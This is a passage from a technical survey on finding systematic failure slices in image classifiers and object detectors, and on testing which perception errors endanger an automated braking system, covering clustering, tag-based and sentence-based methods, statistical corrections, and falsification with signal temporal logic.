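According to the paper's abstract, Domino also produced the exact name of the slice in 35% of settings. The detailed results cover only photographs and count synonyms as correct. Domino's first phrase was right for 34.7% of rare slices, 41.0% of correlation slices and 39.0% of slices with wrong labels, so the abstract's 35% seems to refer only to rare slices. The right name was among the first ten phrases for about half of the slices.

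A simpler method did better than Domino on the correlation slices in photographs. It only groups images by true label and prediction, so all birds classified as "no bird" form one group. When the classifier relies on the sky, this group is mostly birds without sky, so clustering is unnecessary. Correlation slices make up 706 of the 1,235 settings. Domino's clustering helped most on the other two types, where its precision-at-10 on photographs was 0.639, about twice that of the next-best method.

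The shared space for images and text also mattered less for finding slices than for naming them. With trained classifiers on photographs, CLIP did no better than BiT, a model trained on images alone. Both beat the classifier's own internal representation by nearly 15 points.

### Spotlight: one region of high loss

Domino divides the whole embedding space into clusters, good and bad. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search only for a region in which the classifier's loss is high. They use the classifier's last hidden layer as the embedding and give every image a weight that falls with its distance from a centre $\mu$:

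$$k_i = \max\big(1 - a\lVert z_i - \mu\rVert^2,\ 0\big)$$

The search moves the centre and adjusts the width, which depends on $a$, to maximise the weighted average of the losses $\ell_i$:

$$\max_{\mu,\,a}\ \frac{\sum_i k_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i k_i} \quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_i k_i \geq S$$

Without the minimum size $S$, the region would shrink to the single image with the highest loss. For images, d'Eon and colleagues set $S$ at 2% of the data, after finding that much smaller regions had no visible theme and much larger ones were too broad. To find another region, they reduce the losses of the images already covered and search again.

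They applied the method to a classifier that predicts the perceived gender of a face. The first five regions contained faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The search used no labels for age, race or lighting. On ImageNet, the regions were broader and covered families of categories that the classifier confuses with one another, such as tools, green plants or dogs. These are less useful to an engineer than a condition such as poor light.

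Because Spotlight uses only the loss, it can put missed birds and false alarms into one region. Domino models labels and predictions separately to avoid this.

### Failure directions

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, replace clusters with a straight line. For every class, they train a linear support vector machine, which looks for the flat boundary that best separates the correctly classified images from the misclassified ones in CLIP's embedding space. The direction $w$ at right angles to this boundary runs from hard images to easy ones. A caption with embedding $c$ gets the score

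$$w \cdot \frac{c - r}{\lVert c - r\rVert}$$

where $r$ is the embedding of a general caption such as "a photo of a cat". The caption with the lowest score describes the hard images. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, these were white cats on grass.

In one test, a classifier learned to tell old faces from young ones using data in which most old faces were men's and most young faces were women's. Old women and young men made up 33% of the test data but 89% of the images the method flagged.

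A test on chest X-rays used no planted failure. Among patients without fluid around the lungs, 38.2% of the images were AP views, in which the X-rays pass from front to back. The more common PA view, from back to front, is usually clearer but requires a patient who can stand. AP views made up 55.4% of the classifier's errors and 59.8% of the flagged images. Since the overall error rate was 12.6%, the classifier must have been wrong on about 18% of AP views and 9% of the others. The error rate on AP views is about twice as high, but the difference of about 9 points would just miss the 10-point threshold that Eyuboglu and colleagues used.

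The method finds only one direction for each class. If a detector misses pedestrians both in rain and behind parked cars, a single direction has to represent both conditions or leave one out.

### Exaggerating the bias before clustering

*FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) looks for images that break a correlation in the training data, such as birds on water when most birds appear on grass. An ordinary classifier may recognise birds in both settings, so its outputs do not clearly separate the two groups. FACTS therefore trains a second classifier with a heavy penalty on large weights. The penalty limits what the classifier can learn, so it relies on the easiest cue, here the grass, and gives birds on water low confidence. FACTS then clusters the images within each class using these outputs and the CLIP embeddings.

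The main test used photographs of six classes, each linked to one setting, with five slices per class that broke the link, 30 in all. With the strongest link, precision-at-10 was 0.62 for FACTS, 0.27 for Domino and 0.19 for failure directions, which can return only one slice per class. Most of the gain came from the biased classifier, since its outputs alone reached 0.58, compared with 0.38 for the CLIP embeddings alone. On two simpler data sets with at most one such slice per class, FACTS matched Domino.

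FACTS finds the weaknesses of a biased classifier that is not intended for use. An engineer still has to measure the original classifier on every cluster, because it may correctly classify the images that the biased one gets wrong.

### Why constructed tests can flatter a method

Precision-at-10 doesn't measure how much of a slice a cluster recovers. In the test by Yenamandra and colleagues, the best-matching Domino cluster recovered on average only 15% of a planted slice's images, and the best FACTS cluster recovered 34%. Ten typical images may be enough for a person to recognise a theme, but an engineer needs the rest to judge how large the problem is.

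Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) also point out, in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, that earlier tests mostly planted one slice per classifier, whereas real classifiers probably have several. The methods did worse as the number of planted slices rose from one to three, often because they merged two slices into one cluster. With photographs, researchers know only the slices they planted, so when a method returns something else, they can't tell whether it is a false alarm or a real weakness.

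Plumb and colleagues first used synthetic images of simple shapes, for which they knew every slice. They then planted slices such as "elephants with people" in classifiers trained on COCO photographs. They counted a slice as found if clusters that lay mostly inside it together covered most of it, with "most" meaning 80% for the synthetic images and only 50% for the photographs. The methods they compared included Barlow, which uses a decision tree, and their own PlaneSpot, which reduces the classifier's internal representation to two dimensions before clustering.

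| Method | Slices found, synthetic images | Slices found, COCO photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

All four methods found far fewer slices in the photographs, despite the easier standard. Spotlight and Domino also swapped ranks, partly because CLIP's training images resemble photographs more than drawings of squares. The scoring may explain part of the drop, since it counts only planted weaknesses and ignores any natural ones the methods find.

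The planted slices were also unusually severe. Plumb and colleagues created them by mislabeling the training images in a slice, and on synthetic images the classifiers then got nearly every image in the slice wrong. It is an open question whether planted failures are representative of the natural ones these methods are meant to find. The X-ray example, with error rates of 18% and 9%, suggests that some natural failures are much less severe.

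Methods that search for errors can also exaggerate a weakness. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. If a method returns only the other 10%, the cluster looks coherent and has a 100% error rate, so an engineer may conclude that the classifier can't recognise zebras near people. Domino tends to form clusters with uniform predictions, which makes this mistake more likely.

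### Can people describe the clusters correctly?

Johnson and colleagues tested whether people draw the right conclusions from such clusters. Their 15 participants were computer science students with a graduate course or work experience in machine learning or computer vision. The model was a ResNet-18 that identifies the objects in COCO photographs, and the researchers had not added any artificial weaknesses to it.

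Each participant saw 12 groups of 20 photographs, all of one kind of object, such as trains or broccoli, with the model's misses outlined in red. The groups came from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random selection of misses, and participants did not know which. For each group, they described the kind of photograph they thought the model did badly on and marked the photographs that fitted their description.

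Johnson and colleagues then collected up to 40 photographs that matched each description, including ones the model had handled correctly. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photographs was at least 20 points below its accuracy for that kind of object.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Photographs that fitted, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random misses | 35% | 8.8 |
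| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over random misses was statistically significant. PlaneSpot had found more of the planted slices than Domino in the COCO test but did not lead to more correct descriptions here.

The clusters from both methods were easier to describe than random misses, but descriptions that fitted their clusters well were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted the description, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for the two methods overall. The zebra example would lead us to expect this, because a group can fit a description perfectly and still leave out the photographs that the model got right.

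People also interpreted the same cluster differently. The three participants who saw a cluster all gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the clusters, and all three disagreed for 30%. Everyone gave equivalent descriptions for one cluster that showed broccoli on pizza.

The percentages cover 136 of the 180 descriptions, because Johnson and colleagues could not find 15 matching photographs for each of the others. This limitation matters more for driving, where the most concerning conditions may be too rare in the available photographs to test. The study was also small, and its participants did not know the application as well as a driving engineer would. Still, more than a quarter of the descriptions based on Domino's clusters were wrong, so such descriptions need to be checked on new images, as Kim and colleagues' rules did.

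### Use as baselines in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still compare new methods with these older ones. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) uses Spotlight, Domino and PlaneSpot as baselines. *GH-ESD* (2025) uses Domino, FACTS and "FD", which the paper expands as "Feature Discovery" but which is probably failure directions. *CB-SLICE* (2026) compares itself with Domino, Spotlight and two others, and still reports precision-at-10. Domino is the only method that all three papers include.

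Nearly all of this work concerns classifiers that give a whole image one label, but driving requires detectors that find every object in the image. To use FACTS on a detector, *GH-ESD* marks an image as wrong if any of its boxes is wrong. If the detector finds nine cars in a street scene and misses the tenth, the whole image counts as a failure, even though its embedding mostly reflects the street and the nine detected cars.

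## Describing error slices in words and testing the descriptions

Clustering methods first group images and then describe what the images have in common. Other methods start with the description. An engineer or a language model proposes a property, such as "bicycle partly hidden by a person". The engineer then gathers every bicycle with that property, including those the detector found, and checks whether the detector errs more often on them than on other bicycles. This comparison includes the successes that a cluster of failures can leave out. But these methods miss any property that isn't proposed. People also can't search thousands of images for every property, so a VLM usually labels the images, and some of its labels are wrong.

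### Testing every combination of tags

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses attributes with fixed lists of tags. An attribute is a characteristic, such as a person's pose, and its tags are the possible values, such as "standing" and "lying down". The 2023 version, *HiBug*, asked a language model for attributes in general terms and got muddled lists. Its tags for age included "young", "teens" and "12", so similar people ended up in different groups.

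HiBug2 prompts GPT-4V, a VLM from 2023, for attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole, such as its sharpness. It also prompts the VLM to describe how pairs of images from the data set differ and to identify features that would make the task difficult. The VLM then drafts tags for each attribute, adds missing ones based on part of the data, and tags every image.

The next step is to measure the model's performance on every combination of tags. With $n$ attributes of $m$ tags each, the number of combinations of $k$ attributes is

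$$\binom{n}{k}\,m^k$$

With 72 attributes and four tags for each, there are about 3.8 million combinations of tags from three attributes. HiBug2 avoids checking most of them by skipping any combination with fewer than ten images, along with every narrower one. Adding a tag can't make a group larger, so if only eight images show a pedestrian in a red coat, no narrower combination can contain more than eight. This made the search 115 times as fast as trying every combination for three attributes, and 510 times as fast for four. HiBug2 then removes any combination on which the model does better than on a broader one that contains it.

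A remaining combination counts as an error slice if the model's average score on it (the IoU, for detectors) is more than 0.2 below the model's overall score. On 2,481 street images from the KITTI driving data set, Chen and colleagues found 4,808 error slices for the detector YOLOv8 and 2,014 for CO-DINO. Slices can outnumber images because every object belongs to many combinations. The worst tenth of the slices overlapped by 86% on average among four detectors, so much of the difficulty probably came from the scenes and not from any one detector.

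Different slices can reflect the same weakness, so the number of slices is not the number of separate weaknesses. Chen and colleagues retrained a bear classifier on 20 images of white, sitting teddy bears. Accuracy rose from 50% to 87.5% on that slice and from 84.0% to 86.2% on slices that shared one of the two tags, but fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on unrelated slices.

Some of the slices may not reflect any weakness. Suppose a classifier is right on 78% of all images, and a group of ten images counts as an error slice if the classifier gets at least five of them wrong. Even if the classifier is no worse on these groups than elsewhere, 4.8% of them will count as error slices by chance.

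HiBug2 can also propose slices that the available images may not reveal. One method takes a known error slice and replaces one of its tags with the most similar tag of the same attribute. Another asks GPT for likely failures without showing it the model's errors. YOLOv8 performed 64.6% below its overall level on slices from the first method and 18.0% below on slices from the second. The first result is less surprising because that method starts from known failures.

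### Using safety experts' attributes and allowing for wrong tags

A safety engineer may already know which properties matter. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) takes these properties from expert descriptions of the operational design domain (ODD). For pedestrians, they include age, clothing colour and how much of the person is hidden. Most data sets lack this information, so CLIP compares a cropped image of each pedestrian with a text for each possible value and assigns the best match. SliceLine, a search algorithm, then ranks the slices defined by single values and pairs of values by error rate and size.

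CLIP's mistakes blur the differences between groups. Let $S$ mean that a pedestrian really has a property, such as being a child, and let $C$ mean that CLIP assigned the tag. A share $p_C$ of the tagged pedestrians really have the property, and a share $p_{\neg C}$ of the untagged ones really lack it. If the detector's errors do not depend on whether CLIP tagged a pedestrian correctly, the observed error rates are mixtures of the true ones:

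$$p(e \mid C) = p_C\,p(e \mid S) + (1-p_C)\,p(e \mid \neg S)$$

$$p(e \mid \neg C) = (1-p_{\neg C})\,p(e \mid S) + p_{\neg C}\,p(e \mid \neg S)$$

Solving these two equations gives the true error rate for pedestrians with the property:

$$p(e \mid S) = \frac{p_{\neg C}\,p(e \mid C) - (1-p_C)\,p(e \mid \neg C)}{p_C + p_{\neg C} - 1}$$

Suppose 70% of the pedestrians tagged as children are children, and 95% of the others are adults. The detector misses 24% of the tagged pedestrians and 11% of the others. The corrected error rate for children is (0.95 × 0.24 − 0.30 × 0.11)/0.65, or 30%.

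People estimate the shares by checking 60 images for each tag. With 60 images, the 70% in the example has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the corrected rate could be between 27% and 34%. If the denominator is close to zero, the tag carries almost no information about the property, and Gannamaneni and colleagues discard the slice.

They tested the correction on CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces whose attributes people had already labelled. The model under test, an image classifier, should have recognised a person in every photograph but often gave a different label when the person wore a hat. The table shows its error rates for four groups:

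| Group | Before correction | After correction | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Hat, no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |
| Hat, young | 34% | 54% | 50% |
| Hat, not smiling | 36% | 60% | 45% |

In the seven groups that ranked highest after the correction, the uncorrected rates were all too low, by an average of 16 points. The corrected rates were off by an average of 10 points, and six of the seven were too high. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overestimating the rate is the safer mistake. The check on the denominator also removed the group that had ranked first before the correction, people with hats and pale skin, because CLIP recognises pale skin so poorly that the tag was useless.

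The correction can fail when the same conditions cause errors in both CLIP and the detector. Suppose half of the children stand in good light, where the detector misses 10%, and half in the dark, where it misses 50%, so the true error rate for children is 30%. If CLIP tags only the well-lit children, every tagged pedestrian is a child, so $p_C$ is 1 and the formula returns 10%. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that CLIP's errors and the detector's errors are not always independent. Their full formula includes terms for this dependence, but they omitted those terms in practice because estimating them would take too much human work.

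On street scenes from the BDD100k data set, the worst group that Gannamaneni and colleagues found for the detector Faster R-CNN contained 14% of the pedestrians and had a corrected error rate of 22%, compared with about 6% overall. Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour appeared repeatedly among this detector's worst groups. Before the search, the researchers had removed pedestrians who covered only a small area of the image, because neither CLIP nor a person can reliably judge such a pedestrian's age and because size would otherwise have dominated the results.

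### From tags to sentences

Tags are awkward for describing relations between objects. The tags "bicycle" and "partly hidden" do not specify what hides the bicycle, and adding "person" still leaves unclear whether the person is in front of it. A sentence can express this easily, so several methods have language models write the candidate descriptions.

In *LADDER*, Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024) look for features that the correctly classified images of a class have and the misclassified ones lack. They convert the classifier's internal representations into CLIP embeddings, average these separately for the two groups, subtract one average from the other, and retrieve the captions closest to the difference. For a classifier of water birds, these captions mentioned boats, lakes and the ocean. A language model infers from the captions that the classifier may depend on water, and writes several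 sentences for testing this. Images with low similarity to these sentences count as lacking water and form a candidate error slice.

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) still clusters a detector's errors first, but it also produces a sentence for each cluster and lets engineers test their own sentences. Each embedding combines the detected region with its surroundings. GPT-3.5 asks up to ten follow-up questions about the image, another model answers them, and GPT-3.5 then writes an explanation. In one example, a detector mistook three barrels for a car, and the wider view showed that the barrels were in a motorcycle's sidecar. The sidecar is a plausible but untested cause of the error.

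### How GH-ESD proposes and scores descriptions

*GH-ESD*, which researchers at Apple first posted in December 2025, presents a method for testing sentences on individual objects. Each missed object or false box counts as one failure, and objects the detector found in the same image still count as successes.

The sentences come from two sources. The first is the general knowledge of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model. The researchers ask it when a detector might miss a bicycle, for example, or mistake something else for one, and a possible answer is "bicycle lying on the ground". The second is the data. A VLM describes regions of sample images, and a language model collects recurring details, such as what hides the bicycles, and turns them into sentences.

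To decide how well an object fits a sentence, the method gives a VLM the image, the object's box and the sentence, and asks for "yes" or "no". Before it answers, the VLM calculates a number $z$, called a logit, for every possible next word. The score $c$ compares the logits of the two answers:

$$c = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If "yes" has a logit of 2.0 and "no" has 0.5, the score is 0.82. Equal logits give a score of 0.5. In one comparison, this score reached a mean average precision of 0.47, compared with 0.23 when the VLM wrote a number itself and 0.18 when it could also answer "not sure".

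The method then tests whether errors become more common as the score rises. It keeps the objects that score above 0.5, sorts them by score and slides a window along the list. In every window with at least about five objects, it fits a straight line to the errors. It accepts the sentence if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2, which is equivalent to the error rate rising by more than 10 percentage points between scores of 0.5 and 1. In the paper's examples, "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" passed, while "very distant cars" failed because its errors showed no consistent trend.

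### Why the steepest window is a weak test

Choosing the steepest fitted line from many windows tends to select noise. Suppose five objects have scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and the detector misses only the last one. The fitted line has a slope of 20, a hundred times the threshold.

Suppose the detector misses 20% of 100 objects, and the misses are unrelated to the score. If the scores are evenly spaced between 0.5 and 1, the line slopes upwards in about 27% of windows of five objects, always with a slope far above 0.2. The list contains 20 non-overlapping windows, and the chance that at least one of them passes is 99.8%.

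The paper gives slopes of around 1 as examples, so the actual windows were probably much wider. Wider windows reduce the problem but do not remove it. With the same 20% error rate, if windows each cover a tenth of the score's range and contain 400 objects, the slope exceeds 0.2 by chance in nearly 40% of them.

The test can also miss real weaknesses. Suppose a detector misses 60% of closed umbrellas but only 10% of open ones, and the VLM easily tells them apart. All the objects scoring above 0.5 are then closed umbrellas, and the detector misses them equally often whatever their exact score, so there is no trend to find. Comparing the two miss rates would show the weakness. The test might still accept the sentence, but only because of noise in the steepest window.

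The researchers also tried requiring a Spearman's rank correlation of at least 0.5 with a p-value below 0.05. Spearman's correlation measures how closely two orderings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, and the p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the score and the errors were unrelated. Because the correlation uses ranks, close scores no longer produce enormous slopes, and five objects have to be in almost perfect order to pass. However, this version still tries windows of several sizes, which makes it more likely that one passes by chance. It can also miss weaknesses when errors are rare. If the detector misses 5% of the objects in a window, the correlation can't exceed 0.38, even if the missed objects are the ones with the highest scores.

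### The benchmark and its results

To compare methods, the Apple researchers built a benchmark called GESD from 12,116 images of everyday scenes, streets and faces. Three computer vision researchers studied the errors of four detectors and one segmentation model, which outlines objects, and wrote 21 hypotheses for detection and 21 for segmentation. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these hypotheses and correcting the boxes and outlines.

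The table shows the precision among the 5, 10 or 20 highest-scoring objects, averaged over the 21 detection slices:

| Method | First 5 | First 10 | First 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS, adapted to detectors | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| HiBug, adapted to detectors | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| HiBug2 with GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| HiBug2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| GH-ESD | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

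When both use the same language model, HiBug2 almost matches GH-ESD on the first five objects but falls behind further down the list. GH-ESD takes sentences from general knowledge and from the data, and the general-knowledge sentences were more useful. Used alone, they reached a precision of 0.62 on the first ten objects, compared with 0.21 for sentences from the data.

A description can have high precision and still be wrong. For the expert slice of missed people inside cars, the best match was "out of focus person", with a precision of 0.9. An engineer who followed this description would collect images of blurred pedestrians instead of people in cars. On the segmentation task, the best match for aeroplanes whose outlines were wrong because of occlusion was "airplanes with custom paint jobs", also with a precision of 0.9.

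The researchers therefore also compared the descriptions. GH-ESD produced 102 sentences, of which 74% matched an expert slice, and together they covered 90% of the expert slices. HiBug2 produced 3,666 tag combinations, of which 36% matched, and together they covered 71%. GH-ESD's shorter list is an advantage because an engineer could read it in a few minutes. But Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses and judged the matches, so it may have favoured its own way of describing things.

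The benchmark also removes the errors that would make the task hardest, because the researchers replaced the detector's output with the correct answer for every object outside the expert slices. A sentence unrelated to these slices then applies to objects without any errors, so its slope is exactly zero in every window. On a real detector, such a sentence would apply to objects with scattered errors, which make the steepest-window test give wrong results. On the benchmark, the slope test scored an F1 of 0.77 and the rank correlation 0.78, but neither figure measures how many false alarms an engineer should expect in practice.

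### Allowing for thousands of tests

Even a sound test produces false alarms if an engineer uses it often enough. A test at the 5% level wrongly flags about 5% of the properties that make no difference. If none of the 3,666 tag combinations made a difference, testing them all would produce about 183 apparent weaknesses, and testing the 102 sentences would produce about five. False alarms come in groups when combinations overlap, because a few unlucky images can affect every combination that includes them. The overlap does not change the average number of false alarms.

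The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 3,666 tests, each p-value would have to be below about 0.0014%, so many real weaknesses would fail. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results. The engineer sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

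$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

The engineer then accepts this result and all those before it. For example, suppose someone tests eight descriptions of pedestrians that a detector might miss:

| $k$ | Description | p-value | Limit | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | partly hidden by a parked car | 0.001 | 0.00625 | yes |
| 2 | pushing a bicycle | 0.014 | 0.01250 | yes |
| 3 | in dark clothes at night | 0.016 | 0.01875 | yes |
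| 4 | carrying an umbrella | 0.031 | 0.02500 | no |
| 5 | at the edge of the image | 0.042 | 0.03125 | no |
| 6 | in a group | 0.210 | 0.03750 | no |
| 7 | on a crossing | 0.480 | 0.04375 | no |
| 8 | wearing a hat | 0.740 | 0.05000 | no |

Five descriptions would pass without a correction, three would pass with Benjamini-Hochberg, and only the first would pass with Bonferroni. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, the second description passes even though its p-value is above its own limit, because the third description's p-value is below its limit.

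The 5% guarantee holds if the tests are independent or, roughly, tend to err in the same direction. Overlapping slices may not meet this condition. A stricter version, which works for any overlap, divides each limit by $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}$. For eight tests this sum is about 2.7, so only the first description would pass.

*GH-ESD* reports that the results of the rank-correlation version remain stable under the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The steepest slope does not come with a p-value, but an engineer could calculate one by shuffling the errors among the objects thousands of times and finding the steepest slope after each shuffle. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles with a slope at least as steep as the original. This accounts for the choice of window, because the search over windows is repeated for every shuffle. The engineer should also test each sentence on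 images that were not used to propose it, since a chance pattern that suggested the sentence will still be there in the original images.

### Mistakes of the describing model

No statistical correction helps if the VLM assigns objects to the wrong descriptions. Chen and colleagues argue that wrong tags hardly matter because a few misplaced images do not change a slice's average. This is reasonable for large slices and rare mistakes, but the human checks by Gannamaneni and colleagues found that CLIP's mistakes can be common. The table shows the share of pedestrians with each tag who really had the property, on two sets of street images and one of railway scenes:

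| Tag | BDD100k (street) | Cityscapes (street) | RailSem19 (railway) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 84% | 97% | 85% |
| Dark clothes | 76% | 65% | 82% |
| Young | 69% | 56% | 42% |
| Dark skin | 82% | 55% | 56% |

Most of the pedestrians tagged "young" in the railway images were not young. For this group, the correction divides by only 0.39, which makes any mistake in the observed error rate about two and a half times as large. Gannamaneni and colleagues reported age as one of the main weaknesses of the segmentation model they tested on these images, and its worst group had a corrected error rate of exactly 100%. An engineer should look at the individual images before relying on such a figure.

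The VLM can also miss objects that fit a description. On Cityscapes, CLIP tagged only 23% of the pedestrians in bright clothes as wearing them. An engineer who relied on these tags would greatly underestimate how many pedestrians a weakness affects.

Newer VLMs match descriptions to images better than CLIP, which dates from 2021. The Apple researchers tested three scoring models on photographs, using deliberately biased classifiers. Precision on the first ten images was 0.51 for SigLIP, which compares embeddings as CLIP does, 0.69 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.71 for GPT-4o. Changing the language model that wrote the hypotheses made little difference (0.67 to 0.69), so a limited budget is better spent on the scoring model.

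Some descriptions restate the failure they are supposed to explain. GH-ESD's accepted descriptions include "dumpsters or large bins that look like a truck" and "trailers that look like a truck". If the VLM gives high scores to objects that it could almost mistake for trucks itself, the test mainly shows that two models have trouble distinguishing the same objects from trucks. The dumpster description is also of little use to an engineer because it doesn't specify what makes a dumpster look like a truck. "Tall green dumpsters seen from the side" would be easier to check and to photograph.

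### Failure discovery during development

By 2026, developers were using language models to look for failures during training. In *VisionPsy-Nano*, Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026) developed a small VLM for phones using a larger VLM, Qwen3.6-27B, as its teacher. The teacher keeps a catalogue of the small model's weaknesses. In each round, it takes an image and the catalogue, writes questions aimed at known weaknesses, grades the small model's answers and rewrites the catalogue to include new failures.

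The choice of images depends on earlier results. If there are $|S|$ sources of images and the small model has failed on a share $\hat r_s$ of the questions about source $s$, the probability of choosing that source is proportional to

$$\frac{0.35}{|S|} + 0.65\,\hat r_s$$

With ten sources, a source with a 60% failure rate gets a weight of 0.425, and one with a 10% failure rate gets 0.10. The loop therefore visits the first about four times as often as the second, but because part of the formula is fixed, it still returns to sources where the model does well.

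Hashmi and colleagues started the catalogue with weaknesses they already knew or expected. The loop rewrote all of these entries and added new kinds of failure, such as needless refusals and gibberish arithmetic. This partly answers the objection that a property can't be tested until someone proposes it, since the teacher proposes new properties after seeing new failures.

The entries are closer to clusters than to tested slices, because the teacher writes them from failures alone. If the teacher misreads an image, that error can also enter the catalogue. Hashmi and colleagues checked the catalogue indirectly by training the model on data aimed at the diagnosed failures, which improved it more than the same amount of general data in all four areas they measured. This is good evidence that the catalogue as a whole was useful, but not that any single entry is right.

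## Which perception errors endanger the whole system

An error slice shows where a perception model is weak, but an error does harm only if the vehicle then does something dangerous. Most errors are harmless because a driving system analyses many images a second, usually has other sensors, and often has time to recover. To find the errors that matter, engineers test the model in a closed loop with the controller and the vehicle, so that each output affects how the vehicle moves and therefore what the camera records next.

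### Which misses matter to a braking car

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 8} = 25 \text{ m}$$

To stop 2 m short of the obstacle, the car has to start braking at least 27 m away. Suppose also that the camera takes ten images a second, so the car moves 2 m between images, and that the controller starts braking at 27 m if the detector finds the obstacle, and keeps braking once it has started.

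A miss at 60 m has no effect. If the detector misses the obstacle in the image taken at 27 m, the car brakes at 25 m and stops just as it touches the obstacle. If the detector also misses the obstacle in the next image, the car brakes at 23 m and hits it at 5.7 m/s. Misses after braking starts do no harm, because the brakes stay on. If the controller released the brakes whenever the detection disappeared, a miss at 15 m would matter too.

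The danger also depends on the car's speed. At 10 m/s the car needs 6.25 m to stop and has to brake by 8.25 m. Kim and colleagues' traffic-island rule predicts failures at distances up to 8.84 m. If these failures are misses, they begin just before the car has to brake, so it may brake too late. A car at 20 m/s should have started braking 18 m before the misses begin, so they are harmless as long as the brakes stay on.

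### Writing the requirement as a formula

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as speed or distance. Its main operators are "always" (written $G$), "eventually" ($F$) and "until" ($U$), each with an optional time interval. The requirement that the car always stays at least 2 m from the obstacle during a run of $T$ seconds is

$$G_{[0,T]}\,\big(\mathrm{dist}(t) \geq 2\big)$$

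A run either meets this requirement or violates it. STL also assigns the run a robustness value, which measures by how much. For this formula, it is the smallest margin at any moment:

$$\rho = \min_{t \in [0,T]} \big(\mathrm{dist}(t) - 2\big)$$

A run passes if its robustness is positive and fails if it is negative. If the car brakes at 35 m, it stops 10 m from the obstacle and the robustness is 8. If it brakes at 26 m, it stops 1 m away and the robustness is −1.

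Longer formulas also produce a single number. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "eventually" takes the largest value in its interval. A guided search can therefore look for the run with the lowest robustness. However, robustness does not measure harm. If the simulated car always stops where it hits the obstacle, a crash at 5 m/s and one at 20 m/s both have a robustness of −2.

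### Compositional falsification

Testing every combination of speed, distance and image in the full system would take far too long. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, divide the search into one over the vehicle's movement and one over images:

1. Replace the perception model with one that is always right, and find the set $U^+$ of starting conditions from which the system meets its requirement.
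2. Replace it with one that is always wrong, and find the corresponding set $U^-$.
3. Subtract the second set from the first. The result is the region of uncertainty, $U^+ \setminus U^-$, where the outcome depends on perception.
4. Generate images for conditions in this region and look for ones that the real perception model misclassifies.
5. Run the full system with these images and check whether it violates the requirement.

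If the system fails even with perfect perception, the cause is something else, such as the controller or a starting distance too short to stop in. If the system passes under certain conditions even when perception is always wrong, testers can skip those conditions.

Suppose the car in the example also has a radar that reliably detects obstacles within 20 m. With a perfect camera, the car meets the requirement from any starting distance of at least $v^2/16 + 2$ metres. If the camera never detects anything, the car cannot brake before 20 m, which is early enough only at speeds up to 17 m/s. The region of uncertainty therefore contains speeds above 17 m/s, with starting distances of at least $v^2/16 + 2$ metres. At 15 m/s, the radar alone is enough, so there is no need to search for images that the camera misreads.

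### Emergency braking in simulation

Dreossi and colleagues applied the method to a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. The car approached a stationary car at up to 40 mph from up to 60 m away, and the distance between them had to stay above zero. Radar measured the distance within 30 m. Beyond that, the system relied on an image classifier to recognise the car ahead, so only starting distances above 30 m could belong to the region of uncertainty.

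For the image search, they put a car on a picture of a desert road and varied its sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They ran two ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on 1,000 such pictures spread evenly over the three features, and interpolated the results to predict the classifiers' answers for other values of these features. On 300 new pictures, the predictions were wrong 8.7% of the time for AlexNet and 17.3% for Inception-v3. This is accurate enough to suggest which pictures to check, but those pictures still have to be run through the real classifier.

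AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road and recognise those in either lane. The table shows some of the runs with AlexNet in the full system:

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Car's position in the picture | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | middle | −24.60 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | middle | −23.86 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | far right | 9.09 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | middle | −24.38 |
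| 31 mph | 56 m | far left | 12.41 |

The two pairs with equal speeds and distances best show that the misclassification caused the crash. In these pairs, moving the car sideways in the picture let the classifier recognise it, and the crash did not happen. The values near −24 presumably mean that the simulated car drove on through the obstacle for about 24 m.

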